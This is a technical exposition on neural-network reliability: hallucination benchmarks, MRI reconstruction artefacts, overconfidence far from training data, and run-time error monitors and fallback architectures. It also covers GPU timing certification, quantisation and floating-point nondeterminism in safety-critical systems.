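Published hallucination rates depend heavily on what a test counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%.

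Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because wrong answers made up that share of the 21% of responses that were not correct.

The difference between 4% and 57% makes it unlikely that architecture alone determines how often a model answers wrongly when it should decline. But a low rate does not mean the answers a user receives are reliable. Suppose another model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, answers 3 wrongly and declines the other 77. Its hallucination rate is 3/80, or about 4%. When it answers, it is wrong 13% of the time (3 out of 23), the same as Claude Fable 5.2 (12 out of 91). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, which suggests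 that a model can do well on this measure without knowing much.

Progress has still been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The rise to 67 understates the improvement, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

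Consistency is a separate problem. A language model's network computes the same probabilities each time, but chatbots usually pick each word at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored 92.4%. None of these figures can be converted into a failure rate per hour of operation, because the tests use fixed lists of questions and a deployed system would face different ones.

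### Structures that a scanner never measured

In medical imaging, a network can invent a structure because the scanner did not record enough to rule it out. An MRI machine does not photograph the body. It records a list of measurements y, from which software computes the image x. The two are related by

y = Ax,

where A is a matrix, a table of numbers that gives the contribution of each pixel to each measurement. Operators can shorten a scan by taking fewer measurements than the image has pixels, but then many different images fit the same data.

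Suppose an image has three pixels and the scanner takes two measurements, the sum of the first two pixels and the sum of the last two. A uniform image (5, 5, 5) gives the measurements 10 and 10. An image with a bright spot in the middle, (2, 8, 2), also gives 10 and 10. The difference between the two images, (−3, 3, −3), lies in the null space of A, the set of all patterns n for which An = 0. Adding such a pattern to an image does not change the measurements, since A(x + n) = Ax + An = Ax.

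Every reconstruction method must therefore use assumptions to fill in the invisible part. Older methods use an explicit rule, such as preferring images that can be built from a few simple components. A neural network uses whatever was typical of its training images. If nearly all of those images were uniform, it will return (5, 5, 5) for a patient whose true image is (2, 8, 2), removing the bright spot. If bright spots were common, it may add one to a healthy patient's scan.

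In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and CT images. The first test used an algorithm to search for tiny changes to the image or the measurements that would most damage the reconstruction. With a network called Deep MRI, a change too small to see produced false features that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. Larger changes ruined the image so badly that a doctor would know not to trust it. The same altered data did not affect conventional methods.

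For the second test, Antun and colleagues added small details to the images, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they survived reconstruction. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses erased them all. Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images contained no letters or symbols. A network that failed one test could therefore pass another. The third test gave the networks more measurements than they had trained on, which should improve an image. Three of the five networks that could accept the extra data produced worse images.

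A deliberate search produced the damaging changes in the first test, and Antun and colleagues accepted that such failures might be rare in practice. Later theory explains why no design can avoid them entirely. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) considers a network that correctly reconstructs two images whose difference lies almost, but not exactly, in the null space. If the image with the bright spot gave measurements of 10 and 10.01, a network that got both images right would have to add or remove the spot in response to a change of 0.01. Noise of that size could then create a false lesion or hide a real one.

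Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) quantified this trade-off in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. They showed that a method whose images are always realistic and consistent with the measurements cannot wrongly insert a detail larger than a certain size, which depends on the scanner and on the range of realistic images. But it will insert some smaller false details if its reconstructions for a given scan are all nearly alike. Engineers can estimate these limits without knowing the true image, so a manufacturer could in principle state the smallest lesion for which its scans are trustworthy.

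Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial method for accelerated MRI, is already used in hospitals. In a study quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, its image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. In two patients the artefacts resembled signs of disease, and radiologists could rule out lesions only by checking other images from the same examination. The 84.8% covers artefacts of every kind, so the share that could mislead a doctor may be much smaller.

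### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier, such as one that labels objects for a driverless car, gives a confidence with each answer, usually calculated with a formula called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each category's score and divides each result by their total. The confidences always add up to 100%, even if the picture shows none of the categories the network was trained on, so they may not be low for an unfamiliar object. With two categories, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the other's.

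In the altimeter network with the faulty weight, the warning score rises steadily with altitude when both altimeters agree. If a designer used that score as d, the network would falsely report a disagreement with 50% confidence at 16,000 feet, 85% at 30,000 feet and 99.6% at 60,000 feet. Its confidence would grow as the aircraft moved further from the altitudes its developers tested.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost every ReLU classifier becomes highly confident on some inputs far from its training data. Each pattern of on and off units covers one region of the possible inputs, where the network follows a single linear formula, and the number of regions is finite. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From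 then on, every score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the highest score and the others widens without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. Neither rescaling the confidences afterwards nor rejecting low-confidence answers solves the problem.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran tests on real images. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories, including cats and lorries. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from those categories, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Confidence on the noise should have been about 10%, because noise gives no reason to favour any of the ten categories.

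They then trained the network to report low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But on photographs of other everyday objects, it stayed at 76%.

A later remedy adds one more category, for inputs that belong to none of the others. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, in ReLU networks, this category comes to dominate as inputs move far from the training data, which removes the problem the theorem describes. However, a driverless car is more likely to encounter something close to its training images, such as a life-sized photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, and the proof does not cover such inputs.

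## Detecting unreliable outputs during operation

A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so engineers look for other warnings of error, using methods such as semantic entropy, conformal prediction and out-of-distribution detection. A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as withholding an answer or handing control to a pilot. The fallback architecture determines what the system does after a warning.

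### Semantic entropy

A language model that invents an answer often invents a different one when asked again. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of declining a question if two answers disagreed relied on this tendency. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to measure uncertainty. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

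The input is a question, and the computation has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with random variation in its choice of words. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A program computes the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

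This simpler version of the method needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them and performs about equally well.

Suppose a mechanic asks for a torque setting. Six of the ten answers mean 40 newton metres, three mean 45 and one means 60. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold this answer. Without the grouping step, "40 N·m" and "forty newton metres" would count as a disagreement. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, which indicated uncertainty where there was none.

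Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

Semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If the training text contained a wrong torque setting, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy is then 0, as it is for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and Tan, Sun and colleagues measured it in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent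 ones, which is roughly the level of guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the errors that remain in a larger model are harder for this method to find.

Newer commercial models show the same weakness. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the hallucinated answers came from questions where every sampled answer fell into one group. Pawar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with several successors, including these three:

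- TopK uses the model's probabilities for each word fragment, and how much its confidence varies between answers.
- CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about an answer by how much that answer differs in meaning from the others.
- Stacked is a classifier trained on labelled examples, which combines both kinds of signal.

The table gives their AUC on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using one version each of CoCoA and Stacked.

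| Questions | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Several-step reasoning | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Long regulatory documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
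| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

No successor method performs best on every set, and with 30 to 200 examples per set, many of the differences between the methods could be due to chance. All of them also miss errors that a model repeats with high confidence in every word.

A second model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error and found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore measured how far a model's answers differ in meaning from those of other models. On the SimpleQA test, this raised the AUC from 0.59 to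 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models. The method works best for questions with a single correct answer, since two good summaries of one document can differ without either being wrong. It can also miss errors when models that learned from the same faulty text agree on a false answer.

Other successors refine the original measure. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) replaces the all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, which suits longer answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's raw scores from before softmax turns them into probabilities.

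*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, covered 16 detectors and 17 datasets. On question answering with four small open models, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.66, while the best detectors, which read a model's internal activations, reached about 0.82. Detectors that need repeated answers also took much longer to run. Given one right and one wrong answer, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 still ranks the wrong one as safer 18% of the time. That may be good enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but not to let the rest through unchecked in a hazardous use.

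### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. An unclear image might produce the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the size of the set is the warning. The method works with any model and does not require its confidences to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

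1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and set aside n labelled examples that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label, so a bad mistake gets a score near 1.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new input, output every label whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

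With α = 0.1 and 500 examples, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. If the 451st score is 0.8, the system outputs every label with a confidence of at least 0.2. When the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "empty road" 0.10, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If the new example comes from the same conditions as the 500 others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 positions in the combined list, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or 90.02%. This holds when the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 501 is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from the same conditions.

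A very low error rate requires a very large number of examples. For α = 0.000001, the position in step 3 exceeds n unless n is at least 999,999. With fewer examples, no score in the list is high enough, and only a set containing every label can guarantee that error rate. Conformal prediction therefore has the same problem as testing, which also needs a very large number of examples to confirm a very low failure rate.

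The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so easy cases can conceal poor results on hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage, the share of sets containing the correct label, falls when hard cases become more common. Suppose that 80% of the calibration images show daylight, where coverage is 95%, and 20% show night, where it is 70%. Overall coverage is

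0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

In winter the same car drives mostly in the dark, and the proportions reverse. Coverage becomes

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

The error rate has risen from 10% to 25%, although the network and the threshold are the same and the system performs as well as before on each kind of image.

Even a change in how common each diagnosis is can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a test that drew from the same pool of medical images but changed the proportions of the labels, and the guarantee no longer held.

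Real shifts can be much worse than the winter example. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), researchers calibrated models of chronic kidney disease on one group of patients and applied them to another. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage fell from as much as 97% to between 22% and 25%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients. About three-quarters of those answers were wrong, but a doctor would have seen no sign of uncertainty. The study recommends conformal prediction partly because such a drop in coverage reveals that a model is outside its valid domain. But an operator can measure coverage only after learning the true diagnoses, which may be too late for the first patients.

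Hospitals can recalibrate with labelled examples from the new setting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a way to use unlabelled data to estimate and reduce the loss of coverage. Both methods need data from the new conditions, so neither protects against the first unfamiliar input.

### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, studied this problem for a camera system that finds other aircraft in the sky. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, their report (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats the detector as essential to any guarantee about the network's performance.

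The main difficulty is the size of the input. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and many statistical tests for unusual data fail with so many dimensions. Real views from an aircraft also make up only a tiny part of all possible images, and nobody can describe that part exactly. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend reducing each image to a few quantities and testing those. They consider three kinds of monitor:

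| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating parameters | Altitude, speed, time of day, location | Covers only what engineers thought to list |
| Image quality | Brightness, contrast, amount of texture | Says little about what the image shows |
| Learned detector | A compressed description of the image, often from another network | Hard to interpret |

One recommendation for the traffic detector is to measure image quality separately in each part of the picture, because the sun may wash out one corner while the average brightness remains normal. Correcting the brightness afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because a dark image made brighter may still lack the detail of one taken in good light.

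An alarm from these monitors is more informative than the absence of one. An image whose brightness is outside the expected range is certainly unusual. But an image can pass every check and still be unlike the training data, because the monitors reduce it to a few numbers and discard most of its content. One aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, and a photograph of a traffic cone can have ordinary brightness and contrast.

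Cima and colleagues conclude that no method can determine with certainty whether an input is familiar. Each is a statistical test that sometimes accepts an unfamiliar input and sometimes rejects a familiar one. They ask developers to quantify the probability of accepting an unfamiliar input, but give no figure in their analysis of the traffic detector.

### Fallback architectures

A warning is useful only if the system can do something safe in response. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a simple component takes over when a monitor detects a problem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a version for neural networks, in which the monitor chooses between a high-performance neural controller that nobody has shown to be safe and a less capable controller that is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems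 with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using this architecture alongside testing and proof, because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is not yet feasible.

Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centre line of the taxi route and a monitor can stop the aircraft. The monitor can do so if satellite and inertial navigation show the aircraft too far off course, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if a learned detector flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not rely on the learned detector to enforce safety, because they had no proof that it worked.

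With a fallback in place, the safety argument no longer requires a reliable network, but it does require a reliable monitor. Suppose the network makes λ dangerous errors per hour and the monitor misses a fraction m of them. The monitor also raises F false alarms per hour, and each switch to the fallback has a probability r of causing an accident, for example because a car stops suddenly in fast traffic. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is then

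λm + (λ(1 − m) + F) × r.

In a hypothetical system, a network makes one dangerous error every 100 hours, a monitor checks ten images a second, and a fallback goes wrong once in a million uses. The table shows three invented settings for the monitor's threshold.

| Setting | Errors missed | False alarms per image | False alarms per hour | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
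| Medium | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Strict | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The strict monitor catches the most errors but is less safe than the medium one, because it triggers the fallback 36 times an hour. Under the strict setting, cutting the network's errors by 90% would reduce the total only from 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. None of the settings meets the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major failure condition in an airliner.

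Developers must also demonstrate the monitor's miss rate. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 requires it to catch 3,000 such errors without a miss. If the network makes one every 100 hours, the test takes 300,000 hours of operation, as long as it takes to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour directly. Developers save time only if they can provoke realistic errors in simulation, or if the monitor is simple enough to prove correct. The test must use errors that the network itself makes. A monitor that uses the same camera may fail on the same images that confuse the network, so its miss rate on ordinary images doesn't show how often it will miss the network's errors.

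In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) use a monitor with provable detection limits. A laser scanner measures distances around a car, and a conventional program groups the measurements into obstacles. It can be proved from the geometry that the program detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b at distance x, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the program would be certain to detect a box half a metre high only within 30 metres. To stop within that distance, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared could travel at no more than 68 km/h, even if it reacted instantly. Below the safe speed, the monitor stops the car whenever the neural network misses an obstacle in the car's path.

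The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. An earlier version of the monitor also braked for obstacles beside the car's path, because it had no information about the lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduced this unnecessary braking by giving the monitor the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. They proved that the guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails, but the change adds some risk when lane detection fails too. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving with probability 0.2, an obstacle fault does so with probability 0.5, and a lane fault causes the monitor to fail with probability 0.1. If both faults occur, the probability of unsafe driving is 0.6 without a monitor, 0.2 with the earlier version and 0.24 with the new one.

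Cima and colleagues doubt that this approach works for every task. Stopping is a simple fallback for a car or a taxiing aircraft, though not always a safe one on a motorway or runway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Recognising danger may also be as hard as the original task. A monitor that could reliably detect every aircraft the traffic detector missed would be a better traffic detector. Even a perfect monitor doesn't improve the network, so the system may be safe but switch itself off too often to be useful.

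The traffic detector has one simple fallback, the pilot's eyesight. Cima and colleagues classify a complete loss of the detector as minor if the system warns the crew, because they can then watch for traffic themselves. They classify the same loss without a warning as hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat. On the airliner scale, minor failures are allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as hazardous ones, so much of the system's safety depends on detecting its own failure. Cima and colleagues therefore want the network, the software that tracks its detections and the out-of-distribution monitor to share a high assurance level, which developers could not lower by adding a separate fallback.

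## The cost of running a neural network on certified hardware

Monitors, fallbacks and repeated questioning all add computation, which an aircraft or car must finish in time using only the processors and power on board. A correct answer that arrives too late can do as much harm as a wrong one. At 108 km/h a car travels 15 metres in half a second, so if a detector takes that much longer than usual to report a pedestrian, the driver or autopilot has 15 metres less in which to brake.

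### Worst-case execution time

Engineers therefore plan a critical function around its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on its hardware. A good average or percentile is not enough. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes two conditions for accepting a medical device, one of which is that 99% of its results take no more than 100 milliseconds. On its own, that condition would allow a device running ten cycles a second to produce 360 late results an hour.

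Neural networks are in one respect easier to time than conventional software. A program with many branches may have a rare, slow path that no test has covered, but an ordinary image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. A network with a variable number of outputs loses this advantage, and Cima and colleagues warn that it may not suit a task with a hard time limit. In other networks, nearly all the variation in running time comes from the hardware. A processor may have to wait for data from memory, share its resources with another program, or slow its clock because it is too hot or is drawing too much power.

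### Operations and memory for three networks

Each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition. A small network with five inputs, five hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs has 250 + 4 × 2,500 + 250 = 10,500 weights, so one pass takes about 21,000 operations.

An image detector needs far more computation because it applies the same weights at many positions in each image. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector with about 100 million weights needs about 10 trillion operations per second to process six 12-megapixel images a second. That is about 1.7 trillion operations per image, with each weight used about 8,000 times.

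A language model with eight billion weights uses each of them about once per word fragment, which takes 16 billion operations.

For comparison, Nvidia's Jetson T3000, an embedded computer for robots due on sale in early 2027, has 32 GB of memory. According to 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026), the T3000 can perform 865 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 273 GB per second from memory. The table gives the shortest possible times at those peak rates, assuming every weight is stored in 4 bits.

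| Network | Operations per pass | Memory for weights | Time for arithmetic | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 21,000 | 5 KB | Under 1 nanosecond | 20 nanoseconds |
| Image detector | 1.7 trillion | 50 MB | 1.9 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Language model, one word fragment | 16 billion | 4 GB | 0.02 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |

Unlike the detector, which is limited by arithmetic, the language model is limited by memory, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also notes. An answer of 200 fragments takes at least three seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels nearly 90 metres. The same answer takes 12 seconds with 16-bit weights. Longer answers take more time, so a designer can guarantee a maximum time only by cutting answers off at a fixed length. Semantic entropy needs ten answers, which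 multiplies the arithmetic by ten, and some methods of explaining a decision run the network many more times than that.

The detector would leave most of this computer idle, so speed does not keep it out of an aircraft. Daedalean's vision products need only 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per camera. But Cima and colleagues (2021) found that the ordinary processors (CPUs) available with certification evidence were too slow for such networks. Even a small detector can be slow on a CPU. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a 12.3 MB detector processed about three images a second on four CPU threads. Developers therefore turn to graphics processors.

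### Why graphics processors are hard to approve

A graphics processor, or GPU, contains thousands of small arithmetic units, arranged in blocks that work in parallel. The blocks share a path to main memory. They also share a cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster to read than main memory. If one program fills the cache, another has to fetch its data again from main memory and takes longer, even though its own code and input are the same.

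The delay depends on which other program is running. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that a routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector took between 1.02 and 2.15 times as long beside another program as it did alone. The two programs used separate blocks, so the slowdown came entirely from what the blocks share. An engineer who timed the routine alone and added a 50% margin would have set the limit too low.

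Designers may still want several networks on one GPU, for example to have them vote. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested whether two networks could share a GPU without missing deadlines. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, they reserved half of the GPU's blocks for each network. This reduced the largest network's fastest reliable rate from 33 to 18 images a second, and some results were still late. Together the networks used close to 20 watts, the board's limit, which caused its clock speed to fall to about half. On a larger board with more power, almost no results were late.

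Nvidia's A100, a GPU for data centres, can also divide its memory between programs. This gave the strongest isolation but did not prevent every late result. Martín and colleagues set the deadlines by measurement, accepting a rate if three batches of 1,000 images produced no late result. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that fewer than one result in 1,000 is late under the same conditions.

To guarantee more than that, engineers need to know how the chip works. Daedalean tried to find out and described its difficulties in an appendix to a report by Cima and colleagues. They left the appendix out of the first public version for confidentiality reasons, but EASA published it in January 2024. The appendix assesses GPUs against two pieces of European guidance, AMC 20-152A on electronic hardware and AMC 20-193 on multicore processors. AMC 20-193 was still a draft when Daedalean wrote the appendix.

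Under AMC 20-152A, applicants should assess a chip's errata, the manufacturer's list of known faults. For the two highest assurance levels, they must also show that unused functions cannot disturb the ones they use. Daedalean found that GPU makers rarely disclose errata and treat datasheets as trade secrets. It reverse-engineered part of one driver but could not get the information to finish, even after signing the necessary legal agreements. One AMD chip needed about 650 KB of secret microcode, the built-in software that controls functions such as power management and scheduling. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two chips with the same name can differ in how they route data and how long they take.

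AMC 20-193 assumes that each program stays on the processor core assigned to it at start-up. A GPU assigns work to its cores as it runs, by rules that manufacturers keep secret. It can also take control of the connection to main memory and delay the CPU. Multicore CPUs have related problems. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) reports that in tests on Nvidia's Orin, dividing a shared cache between cores made some programs slower than leaving it undivided.

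Daedalean did not conclude that approval was impossible. The cores in one block run the same instructions almost in step, and a vision system repeats a few fixed tasks, so engineers can measure each task thoroughly and model its timing. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), moving the control loop from the CPU to the GPU reduced the variation in finishing times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, although competition for memory remained.

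Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the designer configures. The designer controls the caches and the schedule, but must also verify that logic and the compiler that translates the network for it. The appendix is one company's account of its own choice, and the products on the market have changed since 2021. 智东西 reported that Nvidia has announced a version of the T3000 with functional safety features for robots that work beside people. Aviation applicants would still need the errata and timing information that Daedalean could not get.

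### What changes when developers shrink a model

Developers can fit a network onto slower or smaller hardware by removing weights that contribute little, which engineers call pruning, or by storing numbers less precisely, which they call quantisation. Replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers cuts the memory by three-quarters. For values between 0 and β, a simple version divides the range into equal steps of size s and rounds each value x to a whole number of steps q:

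s = β/(2⁸ − 1), q = x/s, rounded to the nearest integer.

Suppose a developer quantises the inputs of the altimeter network with the correct weights to 8 bits, for altitudes up to 50,000 feet. Each step is 50,000/255, or 196 feet. If the altimeters read 29,910 and 30,290 feet, the difference is 380 feet and the crew should get a warning. But these readings are 152.54 and 154.48 steps, which round to 153 and 154, so the network receives a difference of one step, or 196 feet, and gives no warning. It still passes all three of the earlier tests if halves round up. With 16 bits, the steps would be smaller than a foot and this error would disappear.

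Practical quantisation methods set their steps more carefully, but they still change individual decisions. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers with standard software and compared each converted network's decisions on 7,854 images with those of the original. All the conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. The table shows some of the 8-bit results.

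| Network | Conversion software | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy test would catch the last failure but not the first two. The converted ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and made 114 new ones, so its total rose by only 12. Evidence about how the original handled a particular image may therefore not apply to the version in the vehicle.

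Rane also found that, in the conversions that preserved accuracy, most of the changes affected images on which the original network had almost no preference between its top two answers. Testing 200 such images, chosen before conversion, was enough to detect all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. This test could still miss rarer changes, and even a perfect match on all 7,854 images shows only that fewer than about one decision in 2,600 changes.

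A quantised network's answers can depend on the chip as well as the conversion. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one quantised file on several processors. Those that used different integer routines agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, although the 32-bit version gave identical answers on every processor. This complicates redundant designs that compare two different chips, because at ten images a second, a 4% disagreement rate would produce 1,440 disagreements an hour with neither chip faulty. Processors that shared a routine agreed on every image, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) also found quantised outputs reproducible across ARM processors.

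Quantisation does not always save time either. In Shin's tests it made ResNet-50 2.1 times faster on one processor and 1.8 times slower on another, which lacked a suitable instruction for 8-bit arithmetic. On a specialised AI chip, accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message.

### The order of addition

Even without quantisation, two computers can get different results from the same weights, because they round after each addition. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

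- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078;
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1.

A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input only if the computer also adds the numbers in the same order. GPUs split long sums between their cores, and the split can depend on the chip and on how many inputs it processes at once. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chatbot can therefore answer identical requests differently, even when it always picks the most probable word, because the server processes each one alongside different requests.

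Tiny differences grow in long answers, since one changed word affects all the words after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a seven-billion-weight reasoning model on a mathematics test with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and group size. In BF16, the model's accuracy across these combinations had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The variation vanished with 32-bit numbers, but they take twice as much memory and twice as long to read. Another remedy is to keep the order of the calculations the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a method that gave bit-for-bit identical results for the model's main matrix multiplications on three kinds of GPU.

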